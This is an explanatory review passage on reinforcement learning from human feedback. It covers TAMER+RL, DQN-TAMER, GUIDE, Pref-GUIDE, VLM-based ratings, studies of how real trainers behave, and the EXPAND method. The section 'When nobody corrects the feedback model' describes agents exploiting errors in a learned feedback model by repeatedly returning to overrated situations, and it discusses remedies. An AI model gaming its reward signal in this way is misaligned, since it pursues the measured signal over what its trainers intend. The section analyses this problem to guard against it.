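The feedback model can also influence what the agent does while leaving the reward untouched. In *action biasing*, the agent adds the predicted judgment to the Q-value only at the moment of choosing:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[Q(s,a) + \beta\,\hat{H}(s,a)\right]$$

In *control sharing*, the agent takes the action the feedback model rates highest with probability $\beta$ and otherwise chooses for itself. In both cases it learns its Q-values from the game's reward alone. A wrong judgment can lead the agent to take poor actions, but it will still record correctly the reward they earned.

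Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared these two techniques with reward shaping and with a hybrid, Q augmentation, which uses the sum of $Q$ and $\beta\hat{H}$ both to choose actions and to update the Q-values. They tested all four on Mountain Car and on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced upright. To succeed fully, a combination had to beat both the reinforcement learning algorithm Sarsa(λ) and the TAMER agent, in total reward as well as in performance at the end. That makes four criteria:

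| Technique | Alters the learning update | Alters the choice of action | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Yes | Only indirectly | Met three | No significant change from Sarsa(λ) |
| Q augmentation | Yes | Yes | Met three | Met all four |
| Action biasing | No | Yes | Met all four | Met all four |
| Control sharing | No | Yes | Met all four | Met all four |

Action biasing and control sharing also earned significantly more total reward than the other two. Knox and Stone conclude that a technique does better the more directly it affects action choice, and worse the more it interferes with learning Q-values. The table shows each technique at its best value of $\beta$, which a first-time user would not know, but the same two techniques also did best when they varied $\beta$ over a wide range. The evidence still comes from two small tasks and three feedback models,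 one of which an author had trained.

In these tests the trainer had finished before the reinforcement learning began. Knox and Stone also wanted a trainer to be able to step in halfway, and a single weight that shrinks with time doesn't allow for that. They made $\beta$ depend on where the trainer has recently been active. The agent describes its situation by a list of features $f$, each between 0 and 1, and keeps a trace $e$ for each feature that rises during training and decays otherwise:

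$$\beta = c\,\frac{e \cdot f}{\lVert f \rVert_1}$$

The constant $c$ sets the maximum value of $\beta$. If the trainer has recently given feedback only in situations where the first feature was active, the traces might be (1, 0). With those traces, $\beta$ is 80 percent of its maximum when the current features are (0.8, 0.2). When the features are (0, 1), $\beta$ is zero and the feedback model has no influence.

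One author trained agents this way, either from the start or after 20 to 25 episodes of learning from the reward. Both techniques earned more than Sarsa(λ) in every condition. The closest comparison was control sharing on cart pole with a late start, where the agents still earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa(λ). Each condition had three training sessions, too few for the differences to reach statistical significance.

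### Keeping two estimates

Zhang and colleagues present *DQN-TAMER* as the deep successor to TAMER+RL. It trains two networks side by side. The $Q$ network learns from the game's reward, as in DQN, and the $H$ network learns from the trainer's judgments, as in Deep TAMER. They meet only when the agent acts:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\alpha_q \hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h \hat{H}(s,a)\right]$$

This is action biasing with deep networks. Both weights start at 1, and $\alpha_h$ is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. Early on, $\hat{Q}$ is nearly useless, and the judgments decide most choices. As $\alpha_h$ approaches zero, the judgments lose their influence and the agent relies on what it has learned from the reward.

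Suppose an agent in a maze stands west of the goal with a wall in between. The trainer approves of every step that brings the agent nearer, so $\hat{H}$ is +1 for going east and −1 for going north. North is the way around the wall, and the agent has learned Q-values of 0.9 for north and 0.7 for east. At equal weights, east totals 1.7 and north −0.1, so the agent goes east. It chooses north only when $\alpha_h$ falls below 0.1, after about 23,000 steps. Because $\alpha_h$ decays on the same schedule whether the judgments are good or bad, a poor trainer's feedback keeps its weight for as long as an excellent trainer's.

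The *DQN-TAMER* experiments used a synthetic trainer that judged the agent by its distance from the goal and ignored walls. The Maze was an 8 by 8 grid with the goal five steps away. The agent lost 0.01 per step and earned 1 at the goal. In one version it observed its coordinates, and in a harder one it observed only the eight squares around it. In Taxi, on a 5 by 5 grid, the agent had to fetch a passenger and then drive to a destination, so the right direction changed after the pickup.

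Real trainers are slow and don't always respond, and the experiments gave the synthetic trainer four such properties:

- Its feedback was binary, +1 or −1.
- It responded with a delay of no steps 30 percent of the time, one step 60 percent of the time and two steps 10 percent of the time. The learning algorithm assumed that all three were equally likely, since nobody would know the true figures in practice.
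- It responded only at random moments, with a high or a low frequency.
- In some tests it stopped for good after 30 episodes.

The learning curves are averages over 30 runs. Reward shaping, done here by adding the judgments to the reward, did better than plain DQN when the judgments arrived immediately, but only about as well when they were delayed. Less frequent feedback hurt every method, Deep TAMER most of all. When the feedback ended, Deep TAMER stopped improving because it had nothing else to learn from, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the reward. DQN-TAMER performed best under all the conditions.

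It is hard to say why DQN-TAMER did better than the shaping agent when feedback was delayed. The shaping agent apparently credited each late judgment to the step on which it arrived, whereas DQN-TAMER spread it over the last few steps. This difference may explain the advantage as much as the separate networks do. The simulated delays were also very short, at most two steps, while trainers in Bowling took up to four seconds to respond. In a demonstration with a real person, a small robot car learned to get through a maze from the trainer's facial expressions. A smile counted as +1 and expressions such as anger or disgust as −1, and the software misread about 15 percent of the expressions.

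### GUIDE: a reward at every step, then a model of the trainer

DQN-TAMER prepares for the trainer's departure by phasing out the feedback. *GUIDE* instead trains a replacement. The procedure has four steps:

1. The trainer watches the agent and moves the mouse up and down over a panel, without clicking. The position gives a number between −1 and +1 at every decision the agent makes.
2. The software shifts these numbers back by a fixed delay, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other tasks, so that each falls on the moment the trainer was probably judging.
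3. It adds each number to the game's reward for that step, $r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{game}}$, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns from the sum.
4. Meanwhile a second network learns to predict the trainer's number from the state and action. After 10 minutes the trainer leaves, and this feedback model supplies the numbers from then on.

GUIDE adds the feedback to the task's reward. This is reward shaping, the weakest technique in Knox and Stone's comparison, but it leaves the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged. GUIDE's agents also choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any point on a map, so they can't check every action to find the one with the highest sum of $Q$ and $H$. Without a direct comparison with action biasing on these tasks, we don't know which would have worked better.

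In *GUIDE*, fifty people who knew nothing about the algorithms trained agents on three tasks. The first was a modified version of Bowling. In the second, Find Treasure, the agent had 15 seconds per attempt to search a maze that it could see only in part. It received +10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for every step. The third, Hide-and-Seek, had the same rewards, but the target moved away when the agent came close. *GUIDE* compared the resulting agents with its own version of Deep TAMER and with two algorithms that learned from the game's reward alone, SAC and DDPG, the second of which GUIDE also uses internally. For the two maze tasks, the comparison also included a dense reward that experts had designed to encourage exploring and getting closer to the target.

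In Bowling, all the methods scored about the same. In the maze tasks, the 15 trainers who did best on cognitive tests produced agents with success rates up to 30 percent higher than DDPG's and 50 percent higher than Deep TAMER's. These agents reached DDPG's level in half the training time. Across all 50 trainers, the lead over Deep TAMER was as much as 40 percentage points. *GUIDE* also measured how much of the maze the agents uncovered. After two minutes of feedback, agents with a trainer already explored faster than DDPG's, but by the end of training they were about equal. The trainer's early feedback therefore seems to have helped by getting the agent to move around the maze.

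Comparing GUIDE with DDPG is more informative, because the main difference is the added feedback. GUIDE and the Deep TAMER baseline differ in how trainers entered their judgments, how the software handled the delay, and whether the agent received the game's reward, and any of these might explain the gap.

The experiment provides less evidence about the feedback model that replaces the trainer. *GUIDE* plots the model's predictions on new stretches of play, and they look sensible. But the agents also kept improving under the game's reward, and a plot of predictions can't separate the two effects. Testing the model's effect would require a comparison group of agents that trained on the game's reward alone after the first 10 minutes.

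### From ratings to comparisons

GUIDE's feedback model has to predict the trainer's numerical ratings, but trainers change their standards as the agent improves. *Pref-GUIDE* uses the recordings from GUIDE's 50 trainers to build better feedback models for the period after the trainer leaves. Its first version, Pref-GUIDE Individual, turns the ratings into comparisons.

An invented example shows why this can help. Early in an Enduro session the agent mostly stays behind the slow car, and the trainer is lenient. Later the agent mostly passes, and the trainer has come to expect it:

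| | Staying behind | Passing |
|---|---|---|
| Early: number of ratings and value | 9 ratings of +0.3 | 1 rating of +0.6 |
| Late: number of ratings and value | 1 rating of −0.3 | 9 ratings of +0.1 |
| Average over the session | +0.24 | +0.15 |

The trainer rated passing higher than staying behind at every point in the session. A model that fits the ratings directly would still learn that staying behind is better, because most of the ratings for staying behind date from the lenient period.

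Pref-GUIDE Individual compares ratings only within a moving window of 10 consecutive ratings, or five seconds, on the assumption that the trainer's standard hardly changes in that time. Ten ratings make 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the two differ by less than 5 percent of the full range, in which case the pair counts as a tie. In the example, each of the two windows contains nine pairs of passing against staying behind, and passing wins all of them. The feedback model $r$ then learns to give preferred clips higher values, using the Bradley–Terry model:

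$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If $r$ is 1 for passing and 0 for staying behind, the model predicts a 73 percent chance that the trainer prefers passing. The trainer does no extra work, because the software derives the comparisons from ratings it already has. However, the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 5 to every value of $r$ leaves all the probabilities the same, but in a task like Find Treasure it would favor an agent that takes longer, because that agent would collect the extra 5 more often.

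The second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, deals with differences between trainers. It trains a separate feedback model for each of the 50 people, and all 50 models vote on each pair of clips. The average vote, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes the pair's label, so a label near 0.5 means the models' votes are split. A new feedback model then learns from these labels.

After the trainers left, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other two tasks. With feedback from the 15 trainers who had the best test scores, Pref-GUIDE Individual did better than GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure. Pref-GUIDE Voting did best throughout, and in both maze tasks it also beat the expert-designed reward. The paper again plots the scores as curves. Removing either the five-second window or the rule for ties made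 Pref-GUIDE Individual worse.

Voting needs far more human time than the other two methods. In a maze task, a GUIDE agent learns from 10 minutes of one person's feedback, while a Voting agent uses feedback from 50 people, which comes to more than eight hours. *Pref-GUIDE* also tested a model trained on everyone's pooled data, which is a fairer comparison with voting because it uses the same amount of feedback. Pooling did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the maze tasks. There is therefore a good case for voting over pooling in complicated tasks, but part of voting's lead over GUIDE comes from having 50 times as many trainers.

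### When nobody corrects the feedback model

A feedback model learns from behaviour the trainer saw, but the agent's behaviour later changes. If the model overrates a situation that never came up in training, an agent that maximizes predicted feedback will tend to find that situation and return to it. A trainer who was still watching would press "bad". Once the trainer has gone, the model's predictions are the only feedback, and more training can make the behaviour worse.

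GUIDE holds out one in five stretches of play to check that its feedback model isn't just memorizing. This check can catch errors on the kind of play the trainer watched, but not on play the agent discovers later.

Xiao and colleagues ran into a form of this problem. Early in training, when the feedback network had seen too little variety, an agent could lose sight of the game and repeatedly visit the same few situations for the feedback reward. They added a penalty whenever two successive screens were nearly identical. That worked in their two games, but it would be a poor rule for a game in which waiting is sometimes correct. They suggest a more general remedy for later work, *potential-based* shaping. It pays the agent for the change in a situation's rating and not for the rating itself:

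$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Here $\phi$ is the rating. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that moves from a situation rated 0.2 to one rated 0.8 earns an extra 0.6, and it loses the same amount when it goes back. A loop back to the starting situation therefore adds nothing in total, and the best policy is the same as without the feedback. The drawback is that the feedback model cannot change the goal, even where the trainer's idea of good driving is better than the driving the game rewards.

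DQN-TAMER protects the agent from errors in $\hat{H}$, including unnoticed ones, by letting $\alpha_h$ approach zero. GUIDE does not fade out its feedback model, but the rewards in its maze tasks offer some protection. The agent loses 1 point per step and the trainer's rating can add at most 1, so wandering with full approval earns a net reward of zero, while finding the treasure still earns 10. This holds as long as the feedback model's predictions stay within the trainer's range. In a task without a per-step penalty, the same model could give the agent a positive net reward for wandering.

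In *Pref-GUIDE*, agents trained on model-generated feedback for 50 minutes, five times as long as the trainers had watched, and ended up with higher success at the actual task than agents trained on an expert-designed reward. This is some evidence that, in these tasks, the agents were not mainly exploiting errors in the model. However, human feedback is most needed in tasks that have no score, where success could not have been measured this way.

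### A vision-language model in the trainer's place

A feedback model learns very little from 10 minutes of one person's ratings. A large vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, already encodes broad knowledge of everyday objects and can judge behaviour from a written description of the task. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge behaviour this way, in a method called ERL-VLM.

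At regular intervals, the software picks random clips or single images from the agent's recorded behaviour and sends them to Gemini with the task description, for example "pull open a drawer". Gemini describes what the agent did and then rates it, typically as bad, average or good. Because Gemini is too slow to respond to every step, a smaller network learns from these ratings to assign a reward to each step, and the agent learns from that reward.

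Luu and colleagues found that the existing method for learning from ratings was unstable here, because nearly all the ratings early in training are "bad" and the method sets the boundaries between categories separately for each batch of clips. It sorts the batch by predicted reward and places the boundaries so that each category holds as many clips as received that rating. If a batch has eight "bad" clips and two "good" ones, the boundary falls just below the top two. If all ten are "bad", there is nothing to separate, and the network gradually learns to rate everything as bad. ERL-VLM therefore includes every category in each batch and gives the rare ones more weight.

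Gemini also gets some ratings wrong. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the network gave to the category Gemini chose. If Gemini chooses a wrong category and the network has correctly given it a probability of only 0.001, the loss is 6.9, and it grows without limit as $P$ shrinks. ERL-VLM uses the absolute error, which can't exceed 2, so a few wrong ratings can't dominate the training. This helped more than any other change that Luu and colleagues tested.

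The experiments tested ERL-VLM on three tasks with a simulated robot arm and on 20 household tasks in a simulated kitchen, grouped into four types. It did better than other methods that use pretrained vision and language models in six of the seven comparisons. One of those methods asked Gemini to choose the better of two clips, with the same number of queries. It did about as well as ERL-VLM on opening a drawer but very poorly in the kitchen, where each method had only 75 queries per task. On picking up and placing objects, ERL-VLM also did better than an agent trained on the simulator's own reward, which is given only for success. On a real robot arm, ERL-VLM learned to open a drawer from recorded demonstrations and succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, compared with 37 percent for an agent that learned from a success-only reward. Each simulation result is an average over only three runs.

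Luu and colleagues take the kitchen results as a sign that vision-language models could effectively replace people in giving feedback. Their main experiments don't test this, because they compare Gemini's ratings with other automatic methods and the simulator's reward, not with people's ratings. A test would have people and the model rate the same clips, then compare an agent trained on the people's ratings with one trained on the model's. The saving in human time is clearer, since each robot-arm task used 10,000 queries, which would take a person more than five and a half hours at two seconds each.

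Gemini also keeps rating new clips as the agent's behaviour changes, so the reward network can learn about situations that didn't exist at the start. GUIDE's agents lose this kind of correction after 10 minutes. Continued rating helps only with errors that Gemini can recognize. If Gemini consistently rates a half-open drawer as open, every new batch of ratings will repeat the mistake. In the tests, using four rating categories led to poorer agents than using two or three, probably because Gemini applied the four categories less consistently.

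## How do real trainers depart from what the algorithms assume?

A synthetic trainer can judge every step by the same rule throughout training, but people lose interest, give feedback late, praise more readily than they criticize, and change their minds about what they want. The algorithms handle some of these behaviors much better than others.

### A museum full of trainers

In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 209 adults and 352 children, trained TAMER agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. Groups of up to four, usually relatives or friends, sat in one room, and each person trained an agent for up to 15 minutes by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. The agent learned only from these key presses. The researchers measured its progress with the game's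 score: 100 points for finishing a level, 1 for a coin or a dead monster, −10 for dying and −0.01 for every step.

The researchers randomly assigned the visitors to four conditions. In two of them, the screen showed a leaderboard of everyone training in the room. In one condition with the leaderboard and one without it, the researchers told visitors that their facial expressions would count as feedback. The expressions didn't count, but cameras recorded them.

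Li and colleagues don't report what share of visitors succeeded. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, that the final scores fell into three clusters, for agents that usually got as far as the first, second or third level. The mean and median scores on the 2015 learning curves both stay below 60, and finishing the first level alone is worth 100 points, so the typical agent can't have finished it reliably. TAMER was capable of more, since agents trained by the lead researcher averaged 120 points on the first level after 12 games. An agent using Sarsa needed about 500 games to do as well.

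The 2020 analysis also leaves out 63 visitors, 53 of whom had misunderstood the instructions, pressed the keys at random or interrupted their relatives. The remaining 498 were therefore, as a group, somewhat better trainers than the visitors overall.

In all four conditions, feedback became more frequent at first and then dropped sharply. TAMER stops learning when the trainer is silent, so an agent that still plays badly at that point won't improve. How much this matters depends on how much feedback the agent needs. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) varied the amount of feedback from synthetic trainers on Mountain Car. Each trainer judged a fixed share of the steps, and the agent added +1 or −1 to its reward. When every judgment was correct, even a little feedback sped up learning greatly, and each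 further increase helped less.

A trainer who loses interest may therefore have already given most of the useful feedback. But the synthetic trainers spread their judgments over the whole session, while the museum visitors gave most of theirs near the start. With feedback timed like the visitors', an agent that reaches the second level of Mario only in the last few minutes will get little help on that level.

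Researchers have tried several ways to make up for the missing feedback. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Knox and others in which the software made the agent behave worse whenever the trainer's responses became rarer. Trainers gave more feedback, but the agents performed worse. The method in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stores the trainer's responses so that the trainer doesn't have to repeat them. When the agent returns to a situation, it reuses the stored response with a probability that starts at 80 percent and falls with every episode, so it can eventually stop following bad advice.

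Li and colleagues also tested whether museum visitors' facial expressions could replace keypresses as feedback. They trained a neural network to predict whether a visitor had pressed "good" or "bad" from two-second clips of the visitor's face, each centred on one of about 207,000 keypresses. It was right 66 percent of the time in the condition with neither a leaderboard nor instructions about faces, and 78 percent in the condition with both. The researchers then replayed the training sessions with these predictions in place of the keypresses. In three of the conditions, the agents did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the condition with both a leaderboard and instructions about faces, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when they learned from the sign of the real keypresses.

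Li and colleagues conclude that learning from faces alone is possible, but every clip came from a moment when the visitor was pressing a key. Faces would be most useful after the trainer has stopped pressing keys, but by then a bored trainer's face may have little to do with the game.

### Judgments no better than a coin toss

Bignold and colleagues' synthetic trainers also varied in accuracy. The agents learned much worse as accuracy fell, and the largest drop came at 40 percent, where most judgments are wrong. Real trainers may be almost this inaccurate.

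Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, asked 20 university students to help an agent learn Mountain Car. Ten gave evaluative feedback, approving or disapproving of the agent's last action. The other ten gave *informative advice*, pressing a key to tell the agent whether to accelerate left or right next. All of them first heard an explanation of the best strategy. They then had half a second per step to respond, which they could adjust, and they stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they got tired. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* gives the averages:

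| | Evaluative feedback | Informative advice |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that were correct | 48% | 95% |
| Steps on which the trainer responded | 27% | 47% |

The students who gave advice also kept going for longer and responded on more than twice as many steps in total. They were more confident that their responses were correct and felt that the agent followed those responses better. Most students in both groups were content with the time they spent.

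The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in the total number of responses is also significant by the usual standard (p = 0.037), but the difference in response rate is not (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count the difference in rate as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, the p-value of the weakest result they accept. With ten people per group, the findings on persistence and engagement are suggestive at best.

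An accuracy of 48 percent on a yes-or-no question is what a coin would achieve. In Advise's formula, with $C = 0.48$, a "good" lowers the probability that the action is best from 0.50 to 0.48. Information theory gives another way to measure the loss. If both answers are equally likely and errors are equally common in both directions, a response with accuracy $C$ carries

$$1 + C\log_2 C + (1-C)\log_2(1-C)$$

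bits of information. That comes to about 0.7 bits at 95 percent accuracy and about a thousandth of a bit at 48 percent. Bignold and colleagues point out that advice can carry more than a judgment in principle, since choosing among eight actions takes three bits and a yes or no only one. In this experiment both groups chose between two keys, so the gap comes from the errors.

The students knew the right strategy, which is simply to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. Bignold and colleagues suspect that many responses came too late and counted towards the next step. An untrained agent picks its actions almost at random, so a "good" meant for accelerating left may be applied to accelerating right. Late advice about which action to take does less harm, because "left" stays correct until the car turns around. The advisers' errors were concentrated in the middle of the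 state space, where the best action changes. If lateness is the main cause, the 48 percent is partly due to the software, and spreading each judgment over several recent steps, as TAMER does, should recover some of the lost accuracy.

The comparison is also unusually favorable to advice, because everyone had just heard the answer. Evaluative feedback is most useful when the trainer can recognize a mistake without knowing what the agent should have done. In a game with a dozen possible actions and no known solution, the advisers would probably have been slower and less accurate.

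### What silence means

The ten students who judged the agent were generous: on average, 66 percent of their judgments were positive, with individuals ranging from 57 to 100 percent. At the museum, only 52 percent of the keypresses in the facial analysis were positive. A trainer who never presses "bad" is probably criticizing the agent by withholding "good", but TAMER learns nothing from a missing keypress.

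Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted 227 online training sessions by whether the trainer responded to correct actions more than half the time, and did the same for incorrect ones:

| Strategy | Usually responds to correct actions | Usually responds to incorrect actions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Yes | Yes | 93 |
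| Reward-focused | Yes | No | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | No | Yes | 6 |
| Inactive | No | No | 3 |

In more than half the sessions, then, silence usually followed a mistake. To make use of this, Loftin and colleagues model each response as two decisions. The trainer first decides whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The trainer then either responds or stays silent. The probability of silence is $\mu^+$ if the trainer thinks the action was correct and $\mu^-$ if not. This gives

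$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Suppose a reward-focused trainer misjudges one action in ten. The trainer stays silent after 10 percent of the actions that seem correct and 90 percent of those that seem wrong. Silence then has a probability of 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after an incorrect one. If the agent starts with even odds, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the action was correct to 0.18 after silence. An explicit "bad" from the same trainer would lower it to 0.10, so silence is nearly as informative. If a punishment-focused trainer has the opposite habits, silence raises the probability to 0.82. If a balanced trainer is equally likely to be silent in both cases, the probability stays at 0.5.

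Loftin and colleagues' algorithm SABL applies these equations to a trainer whose strategy it has been given. A second algorithm, I-SABL, estimates the strategy during training. It can do this because the trainer's explicit responses are evidence about which actions are correct. Once several rewards have made it fairly certain that an action is correct, the agent can estimate $\mu^+$ from the share of later repetitions that get no response.

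In online user studies, agents using the two algorithms learned from less feedback than agents that treated the judgments as numbers. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that they also learned faster. Its task was a *contextual bandit*, in which the agent sees a situation, takes one action and gets a response before seeing the next situation. This setting is favourable because the trainer has a clear opportunity to respond to each action. Deep TAMER's trainers judged about one step in 25, and they hardly ever meant their silence on the other 24 as a judgment of the agent's play.

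Boredom also causes problems for this approach. If the agent is 95 percent sure that an action is correct and the reward-focused trainer from the example stops paying attention, three silences in a row will reduce its confidence to 17 percent. The agent would begin to abandon good behaviour because nobody praised it. I-SABL could adjust its estimate of the trainer's strategy, but only after detecting that the trainer's habits had changed. TAMER ignores silence, which wastes information early in a session, when most people are attentive, but is safer later.

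### When the trainer gives an unexpected kind of signal

Two trainers who respond equally often may still mean different things by their feedback. Shah and colleagues analysed three possible meanings. In *reward feedback*, the trainer reports only the immediate reward. In *policy feedback*, the trainer gives 1 if the agent chose the action the trainer had in mind, and 0 otherwise. In *advantage feedback*, which COACH expects, the trainer compares the action with the agent's usual behaviour.

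COACH handles reward feedback incorrectly because it ignores the discount factor $\gamma$ and so values distant rewards as highly as immediate ones. In an example based on Shah and colleagues' five-state problem, an agent can go left for 4 points now and 10 on the next step, or right for 10 points now and nothing afterwards. Going left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, which is better than going right only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. COACH in effect sets $\gamma$ to 1, so it favors left even when right is better.

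Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH (the E stands for "episodic"), multiplies the update at step $t$ of an episode by $\gamma^t$ and no longer lets the eligibility trace fade. They prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. In general, the agent's policy settles either at a point where no small change would improve it or at a saddle point, where the slope is zero although better policies lie nearby, so it isn't guaranteed to be the best possible policy.

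An algorithm can cope with policy feedback even if it was designed for a different signal. With policy feedback, the trainer gives a 1 only when the agent chooses the action the trainer prefers. If the algorithm treats these 1s as rewards and adds them up over time, the agent still gets the highest total by choosing the trainer's preferred action on every step.

To illustrate the proofs, Shah and colleagues compared E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10 by 10 grid. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates long-term value from immediate rewards. They ran each algorithm ten times with each of policy, advantage and reward feedback, for 150 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. E-COACH and Q-learning maximized the reward with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER learned from policy feedback, struggled with advantage feedback and did badly with reward feedback.

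TAMER fails with reward feedback because it looks only one step ahead. If the trainer rewards only reaching the goal, an agent several squares away gets the same feedback for every direction and has no basis for choosing one. This is probably the rarest mismatch in practice, since Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people don't typically give one-step rewards. The result for advantage feedback is less settled, because TAMER did well with it in experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues.

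The comparison doesn't include the original COACH, so it doesn't show how much E-COACH's changes improved on it. A program supplied all the feedback without errors, delays or lapses of attention, and the proofs assume similar consistency. E-COACH can therefore handle a trainer who uses an unexpected kind of signal, provided the trainer uses it consistently.

### Trainers who change their minds

The museum visitors often changed goals during a session. Average performance rose quickly, then fell in the middle of the session. According to Li and colleagues, visitors first taught Mario to run to the right, which is easy to teach and earns nearly all the points. Once that worked, many moved on to something more ambitious, such as picking up mushrooms, which earn nothing under the study's scoring. Mario sometimes has to stop or go left to get a mushroom, so the agent had to unlearn what it had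 just been taught.

This also makes the score an unreliable measure of the training. An agent that turns back for a mushroom may lose points for doing just what its trainer wants. More visitors may have trained their agents successfully by their own standards than by the score.

A trainer who changes goals is harder to handle than one who gives policy-dependent feedback, keeping the same goal but expecting more of the agent as it improves. Pref-GUIDE can handle a trainer who becomes stricter because it uses five-second windows, but its feedback model would still learn from comparisons from before the trainer changed goals.

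Scalar feedback may help an agent recover from such a change. Li and colleagues replayed the museum sessions with two versions of the same keypresses. The scalar version added up presses that came close together and weighted them by the likely delay, so several quick taps on "good" counted for more than one. The binary version kept only the sign. Agents in both versions improved at first and then declined. Those with scalar feedback later relearned to run right, but those with binary feedback did not in any of the four conditions.

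One possible reason is that a visitor who wants to undo an earlier lesson hits the key repeatedly, and the binary version discards that emphasis. However, the replay favours scalar feedback because the recorded states and actions came from agents that had learned from the scalar version. The visitors were therefore responding to those agents' mistakes rather than a binary agent's. Every visitor also had the same two keys, and none used a scale. The result supports keeping the strength of a response when people express it by tapping, but we can't tell from it whether a slider would have produced better agents. Adding up taps can also backfire, as it did with MacGlashan and colleagues' robot.

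Even more accurate or emphatic feedback leaves out the reason for the judgment. A visitor who wants the mushroom might press "bad" as Mario runs past it. The agent could respond by running right less often everywhere, or only when there is a mushroom nearby. The judgment is consistent with both responses. Advice to turn back would give the agent a better action, but it wouldn't identify the mushroom as the reason either. To learn the reason from judgments alone, the agent would need many more of them, both with and without a mushroom on the screen, and the trainer may already be losing interest.

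## How can a trainer show the agent what matters in the image?

A museum visitor who wanted Mario to pick up the mushroom could have drawn a box around it when pressing "bad". The box would give the agent the reason for the judgment, provided the learning algorithm can use it. EXPAND (Explanation Augmented Feedback) makes copies of the screen, blurs everything outside such boxes, and trains the network to give nearly the same Q-values for the blurred copies as for the original.

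### Collecting the judgments and boxes

An EXPAND agent learns from the game's reward and from the trainer at the same time. In the simulated trials by Guan and colleagues, training repeated four steps:

1. The agent plays four episodes and stores every step in a replay buffer.
2. The software replays a recent episode to the trainer, who judges as many of the actions as he or she likes and marks the objects behind each judgment.
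3. The judgments and boxes go into a separate feedback buffer.
4. While the agent plays on, its network learns from random batches of both buffers. An ordinary DQN update on a batch of game steps comes first, and an update on a batch of stored feedback follows.

In the test with human trainers, the replays came every 10 episodes and the trainer had about five minutes for each.

An entry in the feedback buffer holds the state, the current image, the action, the label (+1 or −1) and the boxes. The buffer records each box as the coordinates of its top left corner, its width and its height. As in Deep TAMER, the agent can learn from each entry many times.

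Drawing every box by hand would take far longer than pressing a key. EXPAND's interface therefore includes an object detector, which finds objects in an image, and a tracker, which follows them from one image to the next. In Enduro, these tools highlight all the lanes and cars automatically, and the trainer only has to deselect the ones that don't matter. Trainers can also pause the replay and drag a box around anything the software has missed. They gave their 2,026 explained judgments in half an hour, more than one per second, which would be impossible if they had to draw each box.

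The software also spreads each response over time, as Deep TAMER does, applying the judgment and its boxes to every image that appeared between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier. This assumes that the same objects matter throughout those 1.8 seconds. Guan and colleagues argue in their talk slides that this is usually true of neighbouring images, but the assumption is less safe when something changes suddenly. If a car pulls into the left lane halfway through the window, the software also applies the "bad" for steering left to images from when the lane was still open.

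How much work the interface saves depends on how well the detector recognizes the objects in the game. A slippery stretch of road, for example, may matter a great deal to a driver but not be an object the detector can pick out, so the trainer would have to draw it.

### Why blur only the unmarked part?

*Data augmentation* is a common technique that makes altered copies of training images. Each copy keeps the original's label, so the network gets more examples from the same amount of labelling. To explain how this helps, Guan and colleagues divide an image into content, which is everything the right decision depends on, and style, which is the rest. If a copy changes only the style, the right decision stays the same, and a network that trains on many such copies learns to disregard the style.

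Ordinary augmentation doesn't distinguish the parts of the image that matter from those that don't, so its changes have to be mild. One common method, random cropping, adds a few pixels of padding around the image and cuts it back to its original size at a random position. This shifts the picture slightly, and the network learns that small shifts don't matter. But the car ahead and the score display shift together, so the copies don't teach the network to treat them differently.

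A stronger alteration might remove what matters in the image. If the software heavily blurs the whole screen, the car in the left lane may disappear along with the scenery. The copy is still labeled "bad" for steering left, though the reason is no longer visible.

The trainer's boxes make strong alterations safer because the software can leave the content alone. Let $x$ be the image, $G(x)$ a blurred version of it, and $M$ a mask that is 1 inside the boxes and 0 everywhere else. The altered copy is

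$$\phi(x) = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot G(x)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A pixel inside a box keeps its original brightness, and a pixel outside takes on a weighted average of the brightness around it. The software does this for each of the four images in the state, using the boxes for that image.

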